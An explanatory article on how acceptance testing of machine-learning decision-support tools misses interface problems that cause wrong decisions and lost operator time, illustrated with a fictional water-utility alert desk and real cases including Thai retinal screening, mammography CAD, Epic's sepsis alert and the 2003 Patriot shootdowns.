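# Testing the operator interface of machine-learning decision support: wrong decisions, lost time and what acceptance tests miss

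## What these tools are and how they come to be accepted

Machine-learning decision support is software that finds patterns in past data and uses them to advise a person making a decision. Its output is a score, ranking, alert or recommendation. The operator is the person who uses that output to decide, such as a radiologist, military analyst, control-room engineer or benefits caseworker. *Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) reports that giving such advice is the most common role for AI in industries where failure can kill people. However, its search of the literature since 2011 found only 13 studies that met its criteria, one of which was that the intended users took part.

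Organisations adopt such tools to get better decisions, or the same decisions at lower cost, but an accurate tool does not guarantee either. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) notes that people who work with an AI system can perform worse than people who work without one. This is often partly because of the forms, alarms, displays and buttons through which the operator and the tool exchange information.

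### Tools that advise and systems that act

An organisation can feed an algorithm's output straight into an automatic process, perhaps with someone standing by for abnormal events, or give the output to a person to inform a decision. Meyer (2024) makes this distinction in *Doing AI* and adds that the person can contribute meaningfully to the decision only if they have information besides the algorithm's output.

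A radiologist who reads an MRI scan with software that identifies possible tumours is using a decision-support tool, because the radiologist still decides what the scan shows. An autonomous infusion pump is different because it adjusts treatment by itself. The University of York's *Considering human-machine interaction* describes a pump in intensive care that adjusts a patient's insulin and calls a nurse to take over when it predicts that it cannot control the patient's blood sugar.

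The defence example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed for the US government. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps for commanders and analysts. In *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, Terrill (2026) reports that, according to defence officials, US forces used Maven to identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in Iran in 96 hours. That is an average of more than 20 an hour. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) does not class a decision-support system as an autonomous weapon when a human makes the decision, even if the system's output feeds a weapon.

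The British Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that helps select claims for Universal Credit, a state benefit, for review. Staff decide what happens to each claim, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. But the model influences which claims they review in the first place.

The person officially responsible for a decision may have little influence on it. Meyer gives the example of a bank employee who approves or refuses credit based on an algorithm's output and knows nothing else about the applicant. Lack of time can have the same effect. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence in military decision making* (2024) raises the concern that users with little time to check or challenge an output will launch an attack based on it without assessing whether the attack is lawful. Evaluators therefore have to find out what the operator knows and how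 much time the operator has, as well as who signs off on the decision.

### A case at the monitoring desk

In an invented example, a water company watches its pumping stations from a monitoring desk. A tool scans the sensor readings and raises an alert when they resemble those that preceded past faults. One operator reviews 10 alerts an hour, spending about 5 minutes on each, and either sends a repair crew or closes the alert.

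An interface feature is anything through which the operator and the tool exchange information. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), defines the user interface more broadly, to include packaging, labelling and training as well as displays, controls and alarms. The FDA models device use as a cycle in which the user perceives information, interprets it, decides what to do and operates a control, and the device responds with feedback that may start another cycle.

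The cycle at the monitoring desk begins with data entry. The operator uses a form to record which stations are under maintenance, because the sensors do not detect this. If the form is slow and the operator skips it, the tool calculates from incomplete data.

When an alert arrives, its sound, colour and place in the list affect whether the operator notices it and which alert the operator opens first. The alert has a score, perhaps 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, and an explanation that lists the readings that contributed most to the score. The operator has to know what 0.8 means, because it might be the probability of a fault or only a position in a ranking.

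The operator then accepts the advice or overrides it. Overriding may take a single button press, or it may require a typed reason and a supervisor's approval, which makes disagreeing slower than agreeing. Overrides allow for work that doesn't follow the written procedure. In the University of York's example, the pump requires an electronic medication order but permits a manual override, since doctors sometimes give an order aloud and write it up afterwards.

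The case ends with feedback to the operator. A message on the screen confirms that the crew is on its way, and a day later the operator may find out from the crew's report whether there was a fault. Without that report, the operator cannot learn which alerts to trust.

### Worse decisions and later ones

A tool can hurt an operator's performance in two ways: compared with working without it, the operator may make a worse decision or take longer to make it. Evaluators of human-AI teams have traditionally measured the same two outcomes, which the National Academies list as quality of performance and completion time.

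Either loss can occur even when the tool's output is correct. The operator may take a correct score of 0.6 to mean "probably nothing" and close an alert on a failing pump. Or the tool may correctly report an abnormal drop in pressure caused by a crew already there replacing a valve, and the operator sends a second crew. The FDA calls such problems use-related hazards. They arise when the design of the interface leads someone to misperceive, misread or misunderstand information from a device, or to fail to act on it, and they can occur without any component breaking.

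Operators may also ignore a correct output. Wildeman (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, used verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low risk scores, disregarded scores in the middle of the range, and were unlikely to change a decision to match a score. The transcripts do not establish that the scores were right, but even a perfect mid-range score would have had little effect on these caseworkers' decisions. Meyer cites a review in which clinical practitioners used decision support on average in 34.2% of the events where they could have.

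Lost time is easiest to see at the monitoring desk. Handling time is the operator's working time on one case, including the time spent reading and checking the tool's output. If ten alerts arrive each hour and each takes 5 minutes to handle, the operator is busy for 50 minutes of every hour. Suppose the supplier adds a fully accurate explanation panel that takes 2 minutes to read for each alert. Each hour now brings 70 minutes of work, so the operator falls 10 minutes further behind every hour, and about 11 alerts are waiting at the end of an eight-hour shift. A burst of alerts causes delay even at the original 5 minutes each. If five arrive together, the operator reaches the last one after 20 minutes.

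Delay and error also make each other worse. An operator with a backlog can catch up by accepting the tool's advice without reading it, but will then accept wrong advice too.

Over-reliance means following the tool's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, so an operator may distrust a tool and still have to rely on it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured reliance and found that researchers disagree about which cases to count. In one disputed case, the operator wrongly dismisses a real fault before seeing the tool's advice, and the tool then gives the fault a low score. Ten of the papers took the traditional view, which counts the operator's mistake as over-reliance. Another ten used an approach dating from 2023 that excludes the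 case because the advice did not change the operator's decision.

The newer approach isolates the tool's influence better, but a tester can apply it only after recording what the operator would have decided without advice, which ordinary service records rarely contain. The plain definitions require only the advice, the final decision and the right answer, but a tester who uses them will attribute to reliance some mistakes that the operator would have made anyway.

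### The stages of evaluation

A finished model usually goes through several rounds of testing and one formal decision before it becomes a tool in daily use. The names of these stages vary by industry, and small projects skip or merge some of them.

| Stage | Who usually runs it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Bench test: the tool's outputs on stored cases, with no operator | Developer or supplier | How often does the output match the known answer? |
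| User test: operators use the tool on prepared cases in a controlled setting | Supplier's human-factors staff, or researchers | Can operators understand the output and act on it correctly? |
| Operational test: typical operators, with realistic workload, equipment and events | Buyer's testers or an independent test body | Do operators make good decisions in time under working conditions? |
| Acceptance: the formal decision that the tool may enter service | Buyer, regulator or the organisation that will use it | Is the evidence good enough, and for which uses? |
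| Monitoring in use | The organisation that uses the tool, with the supplier | Does the tool still help after the work, the data or the software has changed? |

A bench test is easy to repeat and produces the figures that suppliers quote most readily. Meyer lists the usual ones, including precision (the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (the share of real events that the tool catches). These figures measure how well the tool's output matches known answers. The tool's value to an organisation depends on how much it improves the organisation's decisions, which a bench test cannot measure because it uses stored cases and involves no operator.

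User tests include the operator. During design, medical device makers run small tests to find weaknesses in the interface, a step FDA calls formative evaluation. At the end of development they run human factors validation testing to look for use errors that could cause serious harm. FDA defines a use error as an action, or a failure to act, that differs from what the manufacturer expected and that could cause harm, where a device failure is not the only cause. Over-reliance does not fit this definition well, because an operator who accepts a wrong score may be doing what the manufacturer expected.

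Operational tests add realistic working conditions. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tests air traffic systems under conditions that represent expected service, with a representative team of end users. The FAA's *Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2020) lists this as one of ten fundamental practices, and test teams may not drop it when they adapt the process to a project. In US defence, independent testers typically run operational tests, according to *Validation*, a reference page from the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers.

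The word "acceptance" needs care in a contract. The FAA places factory and site acceptance testing under development testing, which comes before operational testing, so a system can pass both before a representative team of controllers has worked with it. The acceptance that matters to operators is the later decision to put the tool into service.

For some medical tools in the United States, no regulator makes that decision. Congress removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device in 2016, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the current official interpretation of the exclusion. One criterion directly concerns the interface. The software must be intended to let clinicians independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the recommendation, according to *A New Era for Clinical Decision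 Support Software*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone.

FDA also says that software for time-critical decisions might not allow such a review, but Covington, another law firm, points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency has not defined "time-critical". If a tool falls outside the device definition, the hospital that installs it has to judge the evidence itself.

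Monitoring exists because both the tool and its surroundings change. The relationship between the input data and the right answer can shift over time, which engineers call concept drift. This happens, for example, if the water company replaces its pumps and the old warning patterns no longer mean what they did. Suppliers also update the software. The National Academies committee considered the usual sequence of developmental and then operational tests reasonable for software that behaves the same way every time, but unsustainable for systems with embedded AI. It called for user testing before each update, particularly when the update changes the information on the screen or how the system behaves.

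### Meeting the specification and helping the operator

Throughout these stages, engineers distinguish verification, which confirms that a system meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it fulfils its intended purpose in its intended environment. The FAA summarises verification as ensuring that the system "is built right" and validation as ensuring that it is the right system.

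The explanation panel at the monitoring desk can pass its acceptance test even if operators fall behind when using it. Suppose the contract requires the tool to display each alert within two seconds and list the readings behind it. An engineer can verify both points in an afternoon, and the panel passes. Because the contract doesn't cover reading time, the test doesn't reveal the 11 alerts waiting at the end of the shift. Finding them requires an operator to work at the desk for several hours with alerts arriving at the usual rate.

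What testing finds also depends on who does it. In US defence programmes, the contractor normally conducts the developmental tests, which compare the system with technical specifications and contract requirements, according to AcqNotes' *Development Test and Evaluation*, a reference page on military procurement. A contractor in that position has little reason to test anything the contract doesn't cover.

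The buyer is partly responsible for the gap between verification and validation. If the water company had required that an operator using the tool clear 10 alerts an hour, and had set a limit on missed faults, the slow panel would have failed verification too. The FAA tries to catch such omissions early by having its test staff help review requirements before approval, to make sure that each one is testable and fits the operational mission.

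## Tools that passed their tests and fell short in use

The water company's slow panel is fictional, but hospitals and armed forces have had the same trouble with real systems. Google built an eye-screening tool for clinics in Thailand, several companies sold software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, and hundreds of American hospitals installed an alert for sepsis. Each tool had good test results, official approval or the supplier's assurance, but in use it took up operators' time or failed to improve their decisions. The Patriot missile system, which used fixed rules rather than machine learning, is an older example of the same trouble.

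The right fix depends on the cause. If the model gives wrong answers, its developer has to retrain or replace it. If the answers are right but arrive too late or too often, or if the clinic has a bad rule for acting on them, a better model may not help. In some of these cases the cause is uncertain, because the researchers had data on outcomes but not on what the operators saw and did.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

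Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes unless it is caught early. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, half of them in Bangkok. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) reports that the national screening programme aimed to reach at least 60% of diabetic patients but reached fewer than half each year.

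Nurses photographed each patient's retinas and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and that the specialist typically replied one to two weeks later. The whole process could take up to 10 weeks, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google's tool could in principle give the nurse a result in less than 10 minutes, while the patient was still in the building.

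In the bench test, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues ran the model on 25,326 stored photographs from Thailand's national programme. The model caught 97% of the cases that needed a referral, while the programme's own graders had caught 74%. It raised false alarms on about 4% of the other images, and the graders on 2%. An expert panel had checked only some of the cases on which the model and the graders agreed. When the researchers corrected for this, the detection rates fell to 86% for the model and 61% for the graders.

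All these figures exclude the 4,595 of 29,943 photographs (15%) that the model or the human grader rejected as too poor to grade. The researchers warned that excluding them may have inflated the model's measured performance, and they called for work on how an image-quality check would fit into screening. The tool already had a CE mark, the European clearance for medical devices, which also covers Thailand. MIT Technology Review noted that such clearances focus mainly on accuracy.

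Google's researchers then visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch nurses use the tool. Many nurses worked quickly and in poor light, and the tool rejected more than a fifth of their images. The study's protocol automatically referred any patient with an ungradable image to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a day off work and a trip to another clinic. Nurses sometimes spent time retaking or editing rejected images. Each image also had to be uploaded to a remote server, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic had screened only 10 in the first two hours.

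A rejection rate per image can understate the share of patients affected, because a normal visit produces one photograph of each eye. Suppose the tool rejects 20% of images and one rejection is enough for a referral. Then 20% of patients get an unplanned referral if bad photographs always come in pairs, and 36% do if the two photographs are rejected independently.

When the model and a Thai grader disagreed in the bench test about whether a photograph was good enough to grade, the expert panel agreed with the model in 71% of the cases it reviewed. Many of the rejections in the clinics may therefore have been correct. The harm to patients came from the rule that an ungradable photograph meant a referral. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes how the team changed that rule during the study, which did not require a new model. Eye specialists began to review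 ungradable images alongside the patient's medical records, and referred patients only if necessary.

The National Academies called the tool "unusable" in the Thai clinics, which overstates the evidence. It sped up screening when the photographs and the connection were good, and Beede told MIT Technology Review about a nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with it. Its accuracy also held up in the field. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. The tool caught 91% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who read the same images, and raised about as many false alarms as they did. *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* (Yuan and Lee, 2022) replied that the expected savings in specialists'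 time and better attendance at referrals were "implied but unproven".

Two simple checks could have exposed the problem earlier. Testers could have counted rejected images in the bench test as cases without an answer, and the clinics would then have known to expect no answer in about 15% of cases. They could also have rehearsed for one morning in a clinic, using its own camera, lighting and internet connection, to find out how many patients a nurse could screen in an hour.

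### Marks on mammograms

Computer-aided detection (CAD) software analyses a mammogram and marks areas that might be cancer. The radiologist looks at the marks and decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. The first commercial product, R2 Technology's ImageChecker, had a built-in neural network, according to SPIE's *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, so it counts as machine learning, although its methods are now old.

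Before the FDA approved ImageChecker in 1998, one of its medical officers told the agency's advisers that the software could mark 31% to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for review than would otherwise be found, according to The Gray Sheet's *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel*. But the early studies in favour of computer-aided detection took place in laboratories and measured whether the software marked cancers on selected mammograms, according to Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*. Bench tests like these count a mark on a cancer as a success whether or not a busy radiologist would act on it.

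Higher payments then led more radiologists to use CAD. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms.

Two large studies compared results in ordinary practice. In *Influence of computer-aided detection on performance of screening mammography* (2007), Fenton, Taplin and colleagues analysed 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities, seven of which introduced CAD during the study. Lehman and colleagues analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009. In the table, sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged positive, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist judged negative.

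| Measure | Fenton and colleagues: before CAD | After CAD | Lehman and colleagues: without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In both studies, the small changes in sensitivity and in cancers found could be due to chance, but the fall in specificity at the seven facilities was not. For every 1,000 women without cancer, radiologists there wrongly judged about 30 more mammograms to be positive. NIH's *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that, as a result, radiologists recalled 32% more women and biopsies rose by 20%. The researchers estimated that CAD led to 156 false recalls and 14 unnecessary biopsies for each additional woman diagnosed because of it.

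Lehman and colleagues found no such rise in false alarms. Perhaps radiologists had learned by then to dismiss most of the marks, which would remove both the harm and the benefit. Inexperience does not explain the lack of benefit, since excluding each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

The ratio of false marks to useful ones makes this behaviour understandable. Lehman and colleagues considered an optimistic case in which CAD reveals one extra cancer in every 1,000 women, and the radiologist has to dismiss between 2,000 and 4,000 false marks to find it. At an assumed 3 seconds each, dismissing them adds between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 20 minutes per 1,000 women. CAD might also save time by shortening the search for faint calcifications, but the study did not measure this.

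A missing mark can also do harm. Lehman and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which radiologists were less likely to judge certain visible abnormalities suspicious if the software had left them unmarked. Relying on the software in this way, by treating the absence of a mark as advice that nothing is there, may explain a result in Lehman and colleagues' own study. Among the 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD, sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. The researchers urged caution because this was a subgroup and clinics may have used CAD on harder cases.

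The false marks are a fault of the model or of the threshold at which it marks something, while the effect of marks on a radiologist's attention is an interface problem. The study cannot separate the two because it used each radiologist's final assessment. When a cancer was missed, those data don't show whether the software failed to mark it or the radiologist dismissed a correct mark.

A modest user test could have revealed the extra recalls before any clinic bought the software. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection*, published in 2003, 19 radiologists read 120 cases with and without CAD. The software marked 73 of the 89 cases without cancer, which a bench test without radiologists could also have shown. With CAD, the radiologists identified cancer in 42% of their readings of cancer cases, up from 32%. But they also recalled 24% of the healthy cases,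 up from 17%, and every radiologist's recall rate rose. The gain in detection might not carry over to ordinary screening, because about a quarter of the test cases were cancers, and these had surfaced after an earlier mammogram was read as normal.

Field results for a current tool are much better. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The system also marked suspicious findings, according to Lund University. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) repeats the trial's interim results, which were 44% less screen-reading work for radiologists and 29% more cancers detected.

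Some of the extra cancers detected might never have caused harm, so the final analysis counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) tested whether AI-supported screening was worse than the standard method by more than a set margin, and found that it was not. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, among 105,934 women. That is roughly 82 women against 93, a difference too small to establish that AI prevents interval cancers. Sensitivity was higher with AI than the 73.8% achieved by standard reading, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups, according to epocrates.

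MASAI tested a new model and a new division of work at the same time. Part of the saving came from taking the second radiologist off low-risk scans. If the 44% saving refers to readings, the AI group averaged about 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2. An American clinic where one radiologist already reads each mammogram has no second reading to save, so it cannot expect the same gain from the same software. The trial also cannot show how much of the improvement over the old CAD came from the better model rather than the new division of work.

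### A sepsis alert and its false alarms

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model that predicts sepsis. Every 15 minutes the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert to staff.

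Hundreds of hospitals adopted the first version of the Epic sepsis model. Health systems commonly install sepsis tools without first validating them on their own patients, according to *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). The best-known outside evaluation came later, from a University of Michigan team in 2021. In that evaluation of admitted patients, the model detected 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were correct, or about seven false alarms for each correct one, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024).

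Much of this problem came from the model. One of its inputs was whether the patient had been given antibiotics, which doctors often order because they already suspect an infection. A model that relies on such an order can score well on stored records by reflecting the doctor's suspicion, but its alert then comes too late to help.

In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first Covid-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives two possible explanations, both consistent with the nurses' complaints. The new disease may have changed the mix of patients so much that the model became less accurate, or the alerts may have been accurate but disruptive because many patients were severely ill and staff were already stretched.

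Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune using data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original. Wong and colleagues evaluated the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, and it performed better than the original at every site. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients flagged by the new version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the original.

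Those percentages count each hospital stay once, but a nurse deals with alerts one at a time. A patient who stays four days receives 384 scores. If any of them crosses the threshold before sepsis begins, the stay counts as a correct prediction, even if many alerts came too early to be useful. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* compares the two ways of counting using the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model scores a random case with sepsis above a random case without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's second version had an AUC of 0.86 per stay but 0.62 per prediction, and it produced about 24 false alerts for every true one.

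Wong and colleagues similarly found that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours. Assuming a nurse spends 3 minutes on each alert, catching one case takes 63 to 105 minutes. The number of alerts is high partly because sepsis is rare, so even a good model produces mostly false alarms.

Hospitals can reduce the burden of alerts without changing the model. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that suppresses further alerts about a patient for 8 hours after the first. It greatly reduced the number of alerts, although the remaining ones were no more likely to be right. But if the first alert is false and the patient deteriorates three hours later, the nurse gets no second warning.

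The score is hard to interpret. Catching 60% of cases required a threshold of 14 at the University of Michigan but 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A nurse who moved from Michigan to Emory would find a score of 30 below the threshold instead of well above it. The model also gives no reliable score during the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the definition of sepsis in that period. If the screen shows a low score during that hour instead of a blank, it may reassure staff.

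These findings don't establish that patients came to harm. Wong and colleagues did not design their study to measure deaths, and they counted alerts but not nurses' responses to them. The alerts also had a potential benefit, because for correctly flagged patients they typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, depending on the site. The accuracy figures may be somewhat generous, because the study's definition of sepsis required a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both.

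A silent trial could have revealed the alert burden before it affected staff. In such a trial, the hospital runs the model on live patients for a few weeks, hides the alerts and counts how many each nurse would have received per shift. The four health systems could not run both versions silently because they already depended on the alerts for care. A hospital installing its first sepsis model does not have this problem. But a silent trial cannot show which alerts nurses would ignore, so it does not replace an operational test.

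### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a missile killed both crew members of a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. On 2 April another killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. In both cases the system had classified the aircraft as an incoming missile.

These incidents are relevant to machine-learning decision support because Patriot's operators saw a label on a screen, had very little time to check it, and believed that waiting might get them killed. The incidents are not evidence of how well machine learning classifies, since Patriot sorted radar tracks with rules that engineers had written.

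A British board of inquiry into the Tornado's loss found several contributing causes. The rules for recognising radar-seeking missiles were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft's identification signal was probably not working. The battery also lacked a communications link that would have given its crew a wider picture of the airspace. The overly broad rules resemble a fault in a model, while the missing link left the operators with no independent information. The board did not apportion blame between these two causes, and probably no one could.

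In the United States, a Defense Science Board task force criticised how crews worked with Patriot. The system operated largely automatically, and the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. An exercise could have reproduced that problem if most of the tracks had been friendly aircraft and some of their identification signals had been switched off, but a test range full of target missiles would not.

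### How common such shortfalls are

These cases cannot show how often accepted tools fall short, because each became public for unusual reasons. Google sent its own researchers into the Thai clinics and published what they found. The mammography studies relied on registries that linked mammograms to cancer diagnoses, and the first still appeared nine years after FDA approval. The sepsis results come from four large health systems with research staff, while 95 organisations were using the model. The Patriot incidents killed people, so governments had to investigate.

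Most shortfalls are less visible. If operators stop reading a score or fall behind on every shift, the organisation may never notice, and if it does, it has little reason to publish. Successes also go unreported, because few organisations will pay to study a tool that nobody complains about, and large trials such as MASAI are rare.

Ten published failures would mean a failure rate of 50% if organisations had installed 20 such tools, and 0.5% if they had installed 2,000. To estimate the rate, researchers would need to list every tool accepted in a given field and period, and follow up each one whether or not anyone had complained.

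Hindsight also makes the missed tests look more obvious than they were. Once a nurse has described the queue at 6 a.m., it is easy to say that the developer should have tried the tool over the clinic's internet connection. Before the visit, the connection was one of many possible problems, and a test team with a limited budget had to choose which to test for.

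## How interface features cause wrong decisions and lost time

A skilled operator using a good tool does not reliably make better decisions than either would alone. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) cites a review of 53 articles that measured the performance of people alone, an algorithm alone, and people with the algorithm's advice. People with advice did best in only 16. At the water company's monitoring desk, 10 alerts arrive each hour and the operator spends about 5 minutes on each. A case can go wrong at any step from data entry to feedback.

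### Data entry

An operator who skips the maintenance form may later spend several minutes finding out why the pressure fell at a station under repair.

Users are less tempted to skip a form that is quicker to complete. Khoobi (2025), in *Effect of Reporting Mode and Clinical Experience on Radiologists' Gaze*, compared three ways of reporting on a chest X-ray: free text, a structured form, and a structured form that an AI system had already filled in. Readers looked at the report for 11 seconds on average with free text, 5 with the structured form and 4 with the prefilled one. With the structured form, novices looked less at the report and more at the X-ray. Prefilling also improved diagnostic accuracy.

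However, a prefilled form is also a kind of advice. Readers made 205 quick eye movements over the X-ray with free text, 123 with the structured form and 97 with the prefilled one. The decrease may mean that they searched more efficiently or less thoroughly. The better accuracy suggests efficiency, but average accuracy can hide cases in which the AI left something out and the reader didn't look for it. A maintenance form with "none" already selected has the same weakness, because the operator can submit a wrong answer with one click.

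Some information never reaches the tool. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The AI used only the image. Seeing the history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to an expert panel's verdict. Operators can make better use of such information if the screen lists what the tool has not taken into account, such as any maintenance done since the record was last updated yesterday.

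### The alert and the queue

Whoever sets the tool's alert threshold also decides how much work the operator gets. Jourdan (2024), in *From Assistance to Empowerment*, trained a detector to find other aircraft in aerial video. Raising the threshold from 20% to 40% confidence removed 35% of the false detections and increased missed aircraft by 3%. Raising it from 60% to 80% removed 99% of the remaining false detections but increased missed aircraft by 21%.

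The number of alerts matters because delay grows much faster than workload. If alerts arrive at random and handling times also vary at random, the average time from an alert's arrival to the operator's decision is:

average time = 1 ÷ (service rate − arrival rate)

The service rate is the number of alerts the operator could handle in an hour of uninterrupted work. At 5 minutes each, that is 12. If 10 alerts arrive per hour, the average time from an alert's arrival to its completion is 1 ÷ (12 − 10), or half an hour, of which 25 minutes is waiting. If a new panel adds 30 seconds of reading per alert, the service rate falls to 10.9 an hour and the average time rises to 66 minutes. At 6 minutes per alert, the operator can handle exactly as many as arrive, and the backlog grows without limit.

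A 10% increase in handling time more than doubles the delay because it halves the operator's spare time, from 10 minutes an hour to 5. The operator needs that time to clear the backlog after a burst of alerts. The formula assumes one operator, a particular pattern of random variation and a desk that has been running for a long time, so delays will be shorter at first in a shift that starts with an empty queue. If every alert took exactly the same time to handle, the average delay would still double, from about 18 minutes to 36.

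By the same arithmetic, small reductions in alerts are valuable. With the slower panel, removing one alert an hour cuts the average from 66 minutes to about 31, and the operator loses nothing if that alert was false.

Many tools also change the order of the queue. Suppose the tool marks two of the 10 alerts each hour as urgent, and the operator always takes those next. At 5 minutes per alert, the urgent ones wait 5 minutes on average instead of 25, and the other eight wait 30. This is worthwhile if the tool marks the right alerts. But if it gives a failing pump a low score, the operator gets to that pump later than without the tool and has no chance to disagree with the score before then.

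Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, studied a tool that works this way. When it detects a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, it moves the scan to the top of the radiologist's queue and displays a bright orange alert with a preview of the suspicious area. Other scans keep their place and get a grey mark. The study covered 117,063 scans and 389 radiologists at one American health system. After the health system adopted the tool, the average time for scans with a clot, apparently measured from the doctor's order to the diagnosis, rose from 3.2 to 3.6 hours, even though the tool had moved the ones it detected up the queue. The researchers suggest that radiologists spent longer reviewing flagged scans, but a longer wait for the scanner, which falls within the measured period, could also explain the rise.

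### Scores and confidence

An operator who sees a score of 0.8 on an alert has to combine it with their own judgement. Agarwal and colleagues tested how well radiologists do this with an AI system that matched an expert panel more closely than 78% of them did. The radiologists' estimates moved 18% closer to the system's predictions, but on average their accuracy did not improve.

The gains and losses from the AI's predictions had cancelled out. The predictions improved decisions when the AI's score strongly indicated that a condition was absent, and worsened them when the score was in the middle of the range. They also improved the decisions of radiologists who were unsure, but worsened those of radiologists who were confident without the AI that the patient did not have the condition.

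Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes by radiologists, who gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own view and treated the two as independent evidence. Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and thinks a condition is 60% likely, and the AI gives 70%. If half of such patients have the condition and the two estimates are independent, the correct combined figure is 78%. But if the AI based its 70% on the same shadow, its estimate adds little, and a radiologist who arrives at 78% has counted the shadow twice.

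An interface can tell the operator when to ignore the score. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias in Screening Mammogram*, reports on a display that sorts mammograms into three zones: reliably positive, reliably negative, and uncertain, where radiologists should rely on their own assessment. Readers detected 61.7% of cancers unaided, 73.3% with a standard AI score, and 95% with the zones (93% in the article's summary). Specificity did not differ significantly.

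The result is plausible because the zones cover the middle range where Agarwal and colleagues found harm. However, it is a conference result, and its test cases were unlike ordinary screening. Only 66.4% of the mammograms that unaided readers judged negative were free of cancer, whereas nearly all negative readings are correct in a screening clinic, where only a few women in a thousand have cancer. One of the researchers called for larger studies in more varied populations.

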